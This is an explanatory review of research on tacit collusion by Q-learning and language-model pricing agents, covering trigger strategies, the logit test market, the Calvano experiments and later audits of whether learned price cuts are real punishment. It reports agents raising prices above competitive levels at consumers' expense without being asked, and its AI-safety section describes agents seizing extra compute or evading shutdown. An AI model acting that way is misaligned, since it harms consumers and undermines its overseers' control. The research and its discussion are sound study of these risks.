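# Tacit collusion among reinforcement-learning and language-model pricing agents

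## What tacit collusion is and why learning agents raise the question

Tacit collusion happens when competing sellers keep their prices high without agreeing to do so or communicating with each other. Each seller responds only to the prices the others post. In explicit collusion, the ordinary cartel, sellers reach the same high prices by talking and agreeing on them. Economists developed the theory of both with human managers in mind, and more recently have had to ask how it applies to software.

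A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's price each period. Some pricing agents are learning algorithms, which start with no information about the market and improve by trial and error. Others are language models, which take a record of past sales and output the next price. The owner usually gives the agent one goal, to maximise profit. In simulated markets, agents given only this goal have often ended up charging well above the competitive level, and some respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, which looks a lot like punishment. Researchers still disagree about whether this is collusion or a failure to learn that resembles it.

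### The temptation to undercut

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, illustrates the basic problem with two sellers who can each charge a low price or a high one. Each earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, that seller takes most of the customers and earns 6, while the other earns 1.

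Suppose the two sellers set prices only once. If its rival charges the low price, a seller earns 2 by also charging the low price and 1 by charging the high one. If its rival charges the high price, it earns 6 with the low price and 4 with the high one. The low price is better in both cases, so both sellers choose it and each earns 2, though each would earn 4 if both charged the high price. The low price is called the competitive price, or Nash price, because neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. The high price is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

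But most sellers compete repeatedly, which gives them another option. A seller can charge the high price until someone undercuts it, then charge the low price permanently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trace this rule, called a "trigger strategy", to the economist James Friedman. A rival facing it has to compare earning 4 in every period with earning 6 once and 2 in every period after that. If the rival cares enough about later periods, it keeps its price high, even though the sellers never communicated.

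The threat has to be believable, and it is here because carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's own interest. Once one seller is going to charge the low price for good, the other can do no better than to charge it too. The punishment also has to last long enough. Harrington describes a milder rule in which prices are low for one period and then return to the high level. With the profits above, that rule narrowly fails, because undercutting gains 2 this period and loses 2 the next, and next period's profit counts for a little less than this period's. Two periods of low prices would be enough to deter a seller that values next period's profit at about 62% of this period's or more.

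### The standard test market

Many of the experiments use the same market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used it for learning algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) reused it for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

Two sellers post prices at the same moment in every period, and each pays a cost of 1 per unit sold. Buyers can choose either product or buy nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller 1, when the prices are p₁ and p₂, is

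q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this form logit demand and use it widely in empirical work. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures differentiation, meaning how far the products differ in buyers' eyes apart from price. If it were close to 0, a tiny price gap would send nearly every buyer to the cheaper seller. At 0.25 the dearer seller loses many buyers but keeps some. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0 (and e⁰ is 1).

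Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both benchmark prices for this market. The competitive price solves

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

where s is the share of buyers that each seller gets when both charge p. The answer is about 1.473. That is well above cost even though nobody is colluding, because differentiated products give each seller some market power. In the textbook case of identical products and equal costs, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, point out, competition would push the price all the way down to cost.

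The monopoly price solves nearly the same equation,

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s)

and comes to about 1.925. The 2s replaces s for a simple reason. A lone seller that raises its price loses buyers to its rival as well as to the option of buying nothing. An owner of both firms who raises both prices loses only the buyers who give up on the product altogether, and so can afford to go higher.

Putting these prices into the demand formula gives the profits. The table also shows the most a seller can earn in one period by undercutting a rival who still charges the monopoly price.

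| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 47% each | 6% | 0.223 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.93 | 36% each | 27% | 0.337 each |
| One seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 against 1.93 | 62% against 22% | 16% | 0.412 against 0.201 |

The monopoly price is about 31% higher than the competitive price and more than quadruples the share of consumers who buy nothing. Each seller is tempted to undercut the monopoly price because doing so raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. Its rival then earns less than it would under competition.

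Researchers report results on two scales built from these benchmarks. The profit gain is the profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, so 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. The price index is the same measure for prices. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ between 0 and 1. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmark prices, the price index is 0.5 but the profit gain is about 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The same behavior will therefore tend to look more dramatic when a study reports profit gains instead of price indices.

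### How patient the sellers must be

How much does a seller have to care about the future before the trigger strategy works in this market? Write δ for the discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. A seller that keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.337 in every period, which is worth

0.337 + 0.337δ + 0.337δ² + … = 0.337/(1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns 0.412 once and the competitive profit from then on, which is worth

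0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping to the monopoly price is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, about 40%. It is a fraction whose numerator is what a seller gains in the period when it undercuts. The denominator is the difference between the seller's profit in that period and its profit in each competitive period that follows.

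The standard experiments with learning algorithms set δ at 0.95. At that value, keeping to the monopoly price is worth about 6.74 and undercutting it is worth about 4.65. At 0.3, undercutting is worth slightly more, at about 0.51 compared with 0.48 for keeping the price.

A threshold of 0.4 is low. At that level, a seller values profit one period away at less than half of profit now, while a realistic figure for software that changes prices every day or every hour would be very near 1. Colluding at a lower price takes even less patience. The threshold falls to only about 0.17 if the shared price is 1.70 instead of 1.925. So impatience is unlikely to keep real pricing software from colluding.

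Besides being patient, a seller must be able to see and remember its rivals' past prices, since it can't react to undercutting without a record of it. Calvano and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that sellers can see these prices in many online marketplaces. Amazon, for instance, lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. Calvano and colleagues also use these requirements to check how they interpret their results. A program with no memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and a program with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to future losses from punishment. If prices stay high under either condition, something other than the trigger strategy is keeping them high.

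### From possible to learned

The calculation shows that permanent high prices can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither seller gains by changing its strategy alone. The folk theorem, a well-known result about repeated games, generalises the point. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs as equilibria, including ones that are better for everyone than the punishment (Bichler et al., 2025).

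The wide range of equilibria makes forecasting difficult. Charging the competitive price in every period, whatever has happened before, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many arrangements in between. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur or explain how sellers who begin with no understanding of each other would reach one.

Harrington separates the question of whether programs can collude from the question of whether they can *learn* to collude when nobody has written the strategy for them. They clearly can collude, because a programmer could write a trigger strategy in a few lines. Whether they can learn to is much harder to answer. A learning algorithm has to divide its time between charging the price that has done best so far and exploring, which means trying prices that don't currently look best to learn what they earn. If its environment doesn't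 change, some methods are guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. But when its rival is also learning, each program's best strategy changes as the other's behavior changes, so the pair may never settle, or may settle on any of several outcomes.

No general theory predicts where learning algorithms' prices will settle. Some results point towards competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proved that one broad class of learning algorithms, those that almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly worse than another's, end up at or next to the competitive price in several standard pricing models. But Calvano and colleagues found that sellers using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, learned to price above the competitive level.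 Because the theory is so incomplete, most of the evidence has to come from running the programs and observing the prices they set.

### Two definitions of collusion

Researchers use two definitions of collusion, and much of the dispute over the experiments arises because writers use different ones.

Under Harrington's stricter definition, sellers collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a seller for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. High prices alone are not enough. In Harrington's example, a group of firms lobbies the government for a price floor. Their prices are supracompetitive, but the firms are not colluding, because regulation keeps the prices up and no firm is disciplining another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso list three requirements for a reward-punishment scheme: a path of prices that the sellers' strategies prescribe,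 a response that makes departing from that path unprofitable, and a reason for each seller to carry out the response after a departure.

The broader definition comes from a 2024 preprint by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, which Fish and colleagues quote and adopt. It covers any case in which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes", whatever strategies the algorithms use. Harrington is an author of both definitions. Abada and colleagues present the broad one as provisional because they consider a precise definition premature. The main argument for looking at outcomes is that high prices hurt consumers regardless of the strategy or learning process behind them. It comes from a separate 2024 paper by Abada and co-authors, which Bichler and colleagues quote in their 2026 study.

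That is right about the harm, but only the stricter definition separates high prices that come from good optimisation from those that come from poor optimisation. Calvano and colleagues illustrate the difference with an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning sellers chose quantities instead of prices. The sellers held back output, which pushes prices up. They held back even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions that make punishment impossible or pointless. The broader definition counts this as collusion, but under Harrington's it looks like a failure to find the profitable move. Calvano and colleagues add that firms would probably soon drop software that optimises so badly. High prices that come from good optimisation would be much harder to get rid of, because each firm would have a reason to keep the program that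 produces them.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty both require an agreement or, in the EU, a "concerted practice". Harrington explains that American courts almost always want evidence that the firms communicated, and that a firm may lawfully raise its price in the hope that competitors will follow. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, called such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Harrington concludes that collusion by autonomous programs is lawful under the same doctrine, and proposes a way to change that. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues instead that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion among people don't carry over to algorithms, and that antitrust law can already be applied to them. According to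 *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), no jurisdiction had yet penalised tacit collusion by independent learning algorithms.

### The connection with AI safety

Power-seeking, in AI safety research, means acquiring resources, influence or freedom of action because they help with many different goals. An AI agent asked to finish a research project might take more computing power than its owner intended, or evade the people who could switch it off, because either step makes finishing more likely. The worry is that ordinary competence at the task is enough to produce this behavior, even if developers never gave the agent a desire for power.

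Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2012. A program trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither is likely to succeed if someone turns it off. Because these intermediate goals are useful to agents, the thesis suggests that agents will probably pursue them more often as they get better at working out what helps them, unless their training or surroundings prevent it.

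Pricing agents raise the question of whether a harmless instruction leads a better optimiser to a harmful strategy that nobody asked for. Fish and colleagues opened every prompt in their main experiment by telling the language model to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", and nothing in their prompts mentioned collusion, retaliation or the need to avoid a price war. Power-seeking can also start from a harmless instruction, but the sellers' behaviour is at most distantly related to power-seeking, because a seller in the test market controls only its price and can't acquire computers or resist being switched off. The market also makes the harm measurable, which is rare in this area.

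Whether more capable agents would also keep prices high depends on why prices are high. If a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, the scheme is profitable, and more capable agents should find it more often. But prices should fall as agents become more capable if the current ones simply haven't learned that undercutting is profitable.

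## Q-learning sellers that learned to price above the competitive level

Much of the later work on algorithmic pricing builds on or disputes the experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. They had Q-learning sellers learn from scratch in the logit market, then examined the sellers' strategies, whereas most earlier researchers had looked only at the prices.

### How a Q-learning seller learns

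A Q-learning seller keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation the seller might be in, and each column for a price it might charge. The entry where they meet is an estimate of the seller's total discounted profit if it charges that price now and the best price it knows from then on. To choose a price, the seller finds the row for its current situation and takes the price with the highest entry. After each period it corrects the entry it has just used:

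new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far one period's experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The last term accounts for future profits, so a price that earns well today but leads to a situation where every entry is low will end up with a low entry itself.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95. If both went on charging 1.78 forever, each would earn 0.323 per period, which is worth 0.323/0.05 = 6.46. Now suppose seller 1's table values a cut to 1.66 at 6.70, which is too optimistic. The seller makes the cut while its rival stays at 1.78, and the demand formula gives it a profit of 0.352. In its new situation, where it has just charged 1.66 against 1.78, the highest entry is (say) 6.20, because low prices have tended to follow such cuts. The update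 is

0.85 × 6.70 + 0.15 × (0.352 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.63

The estimate has fallen, but 6.63 is still more than 6.46, so the seller will cut its price again the next time it is in this situation. If nothing else in the table changes, it takes five such corrections to bring the entry below 6.46. Q-learning is slow because it corrects only one entry per period. Calvano and colleagues chose it anyway, partly because it has few parameters and each has a clear economic meaning.

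### The set-up

A table needs a finite number of prices, so the researchers gave each seller 15, evenly spaced from 1.43 (a little below the competitive price) to 1.97 (a little above the monopoly price). Each seller's memory holds only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and with 15 prices available in each, the table has 3,375 entries. At the start, each entry holds the seller's expected profit against a rival that picks its prices at random.

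The seller explores by picking a random price with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise takes the price with the highest entry. All prices are random at first. In the main setting, where β is 0.000004, the random share falls to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and less than 2% after a million. Through random picks alone, the seller visits each entry about 20 times on average. After 20 visits, the starting value makes up less than 4% of the estimate.

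In each session, a pair of sellers learned together until their behaviour stopped changing, meaning that neither seller's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. The researchers tried 100 values each of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination, for a total of ten million sessions. Nearly all of them settled, taking about 400,000 periods when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly.

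### Where the prices settled

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of α and β, and about 85% in the main setting. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly price. When both sellers in the main setting settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78, which is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price but gives a profit gain of about 87%.

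The pairs coordinated in different ways. Both sellers charged the same constant price in 28% of the main setting's sessions. In another 37%, their prices were constant but unequal, and in the rest, prices moved in cycles, usually two periods long. Sessions with cycles of three or more periods, about 12% of the total, had a lower profit gain of 79%.

The researchers had both sellers' Q-tables, so they could determine exactly whether each seller was optimising. They held one seller's final strategy fixed, calculated the true long-run value of every price the other could charge, and checked whether the other's choices were best responses. In 50.5% of sessions both sellers passed, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium. A seller failed if any departure would have earned it more, however little, and the average loss was only 0.2% of the profit available. Often the ideal price lay between two prices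 on the grid, and the seller had picked the wrong one.

The sessions that passed the test had an average profit gain of 85.4%, against 84.9% for all sessions. The pairs that made no mistakes did not charge less, although they should have if mistakes were keeping prices high. But the test covers only the situations that a pair's final prices lead to. Across all 225 situations, the average loss was still under 2%, but the sellers very rarely played best responses in every one.

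### The forced undercut

The best-response test shows that undercutting was unprofitable, but not why. To find out, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of sellers had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and recorded what both did next.

In one example, two sellers have settled on a price of 1.78, and the researchers force one of them down to 1.66 in period 1. Its rival has no warning and stays at 1.78. The price-cutter's profit rises from 0.323 to 0.352, while the rival's falls to about 0.257.

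In period 2 both sellers follow their learned strategies again. The rival cuts its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The seller that cut first could return to 1.78, but on average it lowers its price further, to about 1.58. It earns about 0.25 at these prices, so it loses more than twice as much in period 2 as it gained in period 1. Both prices then rise, and in most cases they return to their old level within five to seven periods.

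Over the whole episode, the cutter's discounted profit is 3% to 4% lower than if it had never cut. The researchers tested every possible cut from every price at which pairs had settled, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The size of the cut made little difference to the rival's response. Starting from 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13% whether the cutter had gone to 1.43 or only to 1.74.

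None of the pairs learned the trigger strategy. Calvano and colleagues explain that while the sellers are still exploring, one of them will sooner or later pick a low price at random, and a permanent punishment would then trap both. What the sellers learned looks more like the "stick-and-carrot" strategies of the economist Dilip Abreu, which punish briefly and then return to high prices, although the learned punishment is milder and the return more gradual. Even the lowest prices during the punishment stayed above the competitive level. In 92% of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from all 225 situations, including those in which both sellers had departed from them at once.

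The researchers also found that profit gains were higher for the combinations of α and β with deeper retaliation (a correlation of 0.76), and they took this as further evidence that punishment kept prices up. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival cut its price to between 1.5 and 1.6 whatever price the pair had started from. Higher starting prices therefore meant larger cuts, and that alone probably explains at least part of the correlation. Other researchers doubt that the sellers' response is a punishment at all.

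### Sellers with no reason to collude

Calvano and colleagues then ran two controls, one with sellers that had no memory and one with less patient sellers.

Without memory, the profit gain became small, only slightly more than the price grid produces by itself. (The competitive price falls between two grid prices, and if both sellers charge the one just above it, the profit gain is already about 12%.)

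With memory restored, the profit gain fell steadily from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor fell to 0.35. Below 0.35, the gain rose slightly, which theory does not predict, but it remained small down to a discount factor of zero. The researchers suspect the rise is a side effect of the update formula, in which the discount factor also influences how much weight new information gets.

The study's best evidence that the sellers hadn't simply failed to learn comes from two controls: removing their memory and changing their discount factor, which sets how patient they are. The patience test is more convincing because it leaves the Q-table the same size. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, which makes learning far easier, so memoryless sellers might find the competitive price for that reason alone.

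### Changing the market

The researchers then varied the market while keeping the learning settings of the main experiment.

| Change to the main setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 80% |
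| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70% |
| Products are identical | over 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

The results for three and four sellers stand out because early laboratory experiments with people found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four. Some later experiments found more of it. Extra sellers also make the table much bigger, with about 50,000 entries for three sellers and over 750,000 for four, so each entry gets fewer visits. When three sellers were given longer to explore, they learned better and colluded more, and the profit gain rose from 64% to about 75%.

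The pairs in the experiment still coordinated when their costs were unequal, although economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion because sellers have to agree on how to divide the profit as well as on how high to price. However, the way the pairs divided the profit made the total smaller than it could have been. Maximising joint profit would have meant giving most of the market to the low-cost seller, without compensating the high-cost seller. Instead, the high-cost seller got a disproportionately large share of the gain from collusion.

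In the random-demand tests, the sellers set their prices before they knew how strong demand was. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) let Q-learning sellers see demand first, and they also sustained profits above the competitive level. At low discount factors, they charged less in booms than in downturns. Theory predicts this pattern for colluding firms because undercutting is most tempting when there are many buyers to win.

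The evidence that punishment supported high prices was weakest when sellers entered and left the market at random. Fewer than 10% of sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, the punishments were mild, and undercutting would have been profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Yet prices stayed well above the competitive level.

The starting values in the table also affected the outcome. In one variant, the researchers set them very high and switched off random exploration. Each price a seller tried then returned less than its value in the table, so the seller moved on to another price and explored the table systematically. These sellers learned to collude almost perfectly.

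### High output restraint without memory

Twelve years earlier, Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had reported a result that is hard to explain by punishment. Their sellers chose how much to produce, and the market price was 40 minus total output. Each unit cost 4 to produce. Two competitive sellers would produce a total of 24 units and earn a combined profit of 288, while a monopolist would produce 18 and earn 324.

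Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* reprints the full results. With a learning rate of 0.5, two sellers with no memory produced 20.8 units on average and earned 314.7, a profit gain of about 74%. Two sellers with both memory and foresight produced 19.6 and earned 318.0, a gain of about 83%. Calvano and colleagues say that sellers without memory or foresight restricted output even more than the others. That is true in the markets with four or five sellers, but the reverse is true with two. Their main point still holds, because removing the ability to punish made little difference in either direction.

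Waltman and Kaymak explain the result with a simplified case in which two memoryless sellers each produce either the competitive quantity, 12, or a smaller one, such as 10. Each earns 160 if both produce 10 and 144 if both produce 12. A seller that produces 10 while its rival produces 12 earns 140.

Without experimentation the pair would get stuck with both sellers producing 10 (the low-output state) or both producing 12 (the competitive state). One seller experimenting can end the low-output state, while leaving the competitive state requires both to try 10 in the same period. Leaving the competitive state can still be more likely, because the probability that a seller experiments shrinks exponentially with how much worse the alternative looks. That gap is about 160 − 144 = 16 in the low-output state and at most 144 − 140 = 4 in the competitive state, so the two sellers' gaps in the competitive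 state add up to at most 8. With the experimentation parameter at 2, for example, the chance that both sellers leave the competitive state together is about 1.4% per period, against about 0.07% that either one leaves the low-output state. Waltman and Kaymak proved that, if the learning rate is high enough, the share of time the pair spends at low output approaches 100% as experimentation fades towards zero.

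None of this involves a threat, but it does depend on the rule for experimenting. When the researchers gave sellers a fixed probability of experimenting instead, the pairs typically spent most of their time at the competitive quantity. Calvano and colleagues' sellers also experimented at a rate that did not depend on the entries in their tables, which is probably part of why the memoryless ones priced competitively.

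The number of sellers had little effect on this restriction of output. Six memoryless sellers produced 22.6 units in total, compared with 30.9 under competition. Waltman notes that people in laboratory markets with more than two sellers usually end up close to the competitive outcome, so Q-learning is a poor model of human sellers in such markets.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, have since proved a related result for sellers that do remember the last period's prices. Starting from a table of zeros, such sellers can lock in a high price because they never try undercutting and so never learn that it pays. The proof works for any profitable price, including the competitive one, so the price the sellers settle on depends on chance during early exploration. The bound on the probability of lock-in counts only one path, on which every seller happens to charge the same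 high price throughout the exploration phase, so it shows that lock-in can happen but gives little idea of how often. The paper also describes tables that would produce real punishment strategies, so Q-learning can reach high prices either through punishment or through a failure to explore undercutting.

### Sellers that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had the two sellers take turns setting prices, because competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Each price stood for two periods, and a seller based each new price only on its rival's current price.

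The products were identical, costs were zero, and there were seven possible prices from 0 to 1. If both sellers charged the monopoly price of 0.5, each would earn 0.125 per period. Klein compared profits with those in the most competitive equilibrium of the turn-taking game, a harder benchmark to beat than pricing at cost. In that equilibrium, the sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply, and each earns about 0.061 on average.

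After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and 241 of those were at the monopoly price. Klein then forced one seller to undercut in the runs that had reached the monopoly price. In each run, prices spiralled down for a few periods and then jumped back, though the recovery looks gradual when averaged over many runs. The undercutting seller lost money overall.

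With 25 possible prices, the sellers almost never reached a Nash equilibrium. Most runs ended in a repeating cycle in which prices fell gradually and then jumped. The same seller made the costly jump every time, and the other, which profited from it, was the only one playing a best response. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but now partly because one seller had failed to find a better strategy. Klein also reports that the Q-learning sellers did no better than people had done in a comparable laboratory market.

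### Whether learning is too slow to matter

With settings at the midpoint of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Costs, products and competitors would all have changed long before then.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) press this objection in *Artificial Collusion*, which *Management Science* published in 2026. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller gives profit 100 periods away a weight of about 0.6%, so profit that arrives after hundreds of thousands of periods is worth practically nothing at the start. Den Boer and his coauthors also object that the experiments commit both competitors to the same algorithm.

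Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue but offer several partial answers, one of which is that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. Random prices are above the competitive level on average, so exploration by itself can look like collusion. To allow for this, the researchers compared their Q-learning sellers with hypothetical ones that explore just as much but otherwise charge the competitive price. The Q-learning sellers began to earn more early on, though only modestly more at first. Learning would still be costly for a firm, since after 250,000 periods in the main setting a seller is picking more than a third of its prices at random.

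A firm could instead train its agent in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time, and deploy it once it has finished learning. The benefit would depend on how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar rival. When the researchers re-matched trained sellers, the sellers lost most of their coordination at first.

The researchers also point out that prices in some markets, most obviously financial ones, change much faster than prices in shops. At one price per second, 850,000 periods would take about ten days. They admit, however, that their model of demand doesn't fit financial markets.

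Their remaining answer is that other algorithms learn faster. A program that generalises across similar prices can correct many estimates at once, whereas Q-learning corrects one at a time. Calvano and colleagues left this for later research, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) explores it with an agent that also learns to model the other agents' behaviour. The study concludes that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome the obstacles commonly said to prevent collusion in real markets. If so, slow learning is a limitation of basic Q-learning, which Klein thinks firms are unlikely to use on its own.

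## Whether the learned punishment is real

Calvano and colleagues interpret the fall in prices after a forced undercut as a punishment, and their claim that the sellers learned to collude depends on that interpretation. A reward-punishment scheme would make the rival's price fall and then recover, but so would some strategies that don't deter one seller from undercutting.

### The same pattern without deterrence

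Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel give an example in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduce the standard market to two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. A seller that remembers only last period's prices can then be in just four situations, and there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check one by one. (With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.)

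In their example, both sellers charge the high price except after a period in which seller 1 alone charged the low one. If a researcher forces seller 1 to undercut, it earns 0.368 in that period instead of 0.338. In the next period both sellers charge the low price and seller 1 earns 0.223, and then both return to the high price. Seller 1 loses money overall if its discount factor is above about 0.27, so the episode looks like a punishment. But neither seller reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 in every period. The pair is therefore not in equilibrium, and its prices stay high only because seller 2 hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable. Forcing seller 2 to undercut would have revealed this, so a careful test has to force each seller in turn.

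The researchers also trained Q-learning sellers in the two-price market. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both sellers learned a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. This is a real reward-punishment scheme, and with these profits it is an equilibrium for patient sellers. Another 2.4% of runs ended with trigger strategies, and 3.6% ended with both sellers always charging the low price. The remaining runs, about 53%, didn't reach an equilibrium. Yet by the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing came from pairs without a working scheme.

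These figures also count against the most sceptical view, because more than two-fifths of the runs produced real punishment, and the share rose to about 55% when exploration faded more slowly. In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning sellers also learned win-stay, lose-shift. The sellers that Klein trained could also reach collusive equilibria when few prices were available, but with more prices they increasingly ended in lopsided price cycles. Q-learning sellers can evidently learn to punish when their tables are small, but it is much less clear whether they do in the standard market, where the table has 3,375 entries.

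### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the standard 15-price market for two million periods each. They then froze the Q-tables, so the sellers kept following what they had learned but no longer explored or updated. The average price index was 0.668.

The agents responded to the forced undercut as Calvano and colleagues had described. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs went back to their earlier price or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. This answers one objection in *Artificial Collusion*, that the original graphs showed averages and might have hidden many pairs that behaved differently.

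Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for a period. A price rise sends buyers to the rival, so the rival has no obvious reason to deter it. In 960 pairs the rival nevertheless cut its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered much as they do after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found sellers that settled on an outcome worse than competition and punished departures from it. In separate work, Lambin argues that the apparent punishments are spurious and that simultaneous learning causes the high prices.

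Programs that respond to a rival's price rise may still be using a reward-punishment scheme, since the classic trigger strategy reacts to any departure from the collusive price, up or down. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic collusion*, in reply to Epivent and Lambin, and still count the behaviour as collusion. But they admit it is puzzling that programs that learn purely by trial and error would punish a move that helps them.

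Two further tests in the audit are harder to interpret. In one, each seller faced a scripted rival that charged the high price until undercut and the competitive price forever after. Starting from the high price, 1,577 of the 2,048 sellers (77%) undercut this rival within four periods and never got back to high prices. In the other, the average price index against nine scripted rivals was only 0.155. It varied little with the rival's strategy, from 0.12 against one that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. That seems right, but a seller in equilibrium needs only a good response to the partner it has, and a frozen table can't adapt to a new one.

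In the other test, they compared each seller's reaction to its rival's last price with the reaction that would maximise profit in a single period. The average rank correlation was just 0.18, and for individual sellers it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. They take this as a sign that the learned responses have no economic logic. But a perfect trigger strategy that charges a high price only when the rival has just charged 1.78, and the competitive price otherwise, would also score only about 0.1.

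The researchers also checked whether a table of this size can hold a punishment strategy by writing two by hand. One punishes for as long as the rival undercuts, and the other punishes forever. Both fit in the same 225 rows and 15 columns and worked as intended against a rival that undercut for five periods. So if the trained sellers lack a punishment strategy, the size of the table is not the reason.

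### Why prices return

With two frozen sellers, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so prices must eventually settle into a constant pair or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 situations led to the same pattern. These sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut is no evidence that they were responding to the undercut in particular.

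For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on pairs with randomly filled tables.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resting patterns | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Situations that lead to the most common pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that return to the earlier price | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Even tables that encode nothing return to their earlier price 70% of the time, so a return is a weak sign of learning and a weaker one of punishment. It isn't evidence against punishment either, because two sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market do punish, and they return to the high price from all four situations. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and saw it as a sign that cooperation restarts reliably.

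Calvano and colleagues' better argument is based on how both sellers respond to a small forced cut before prices return: they cut much further. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, for example, both charge about 1.55 in the next period. The argument is that a stable system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to overshoot like this, whereas a punishment would. Calvano and colleagues add that the seller they forced to cut lowers its price again as soon as it regains control, although its rival's price was still high, as if it anticipated the rival's response.

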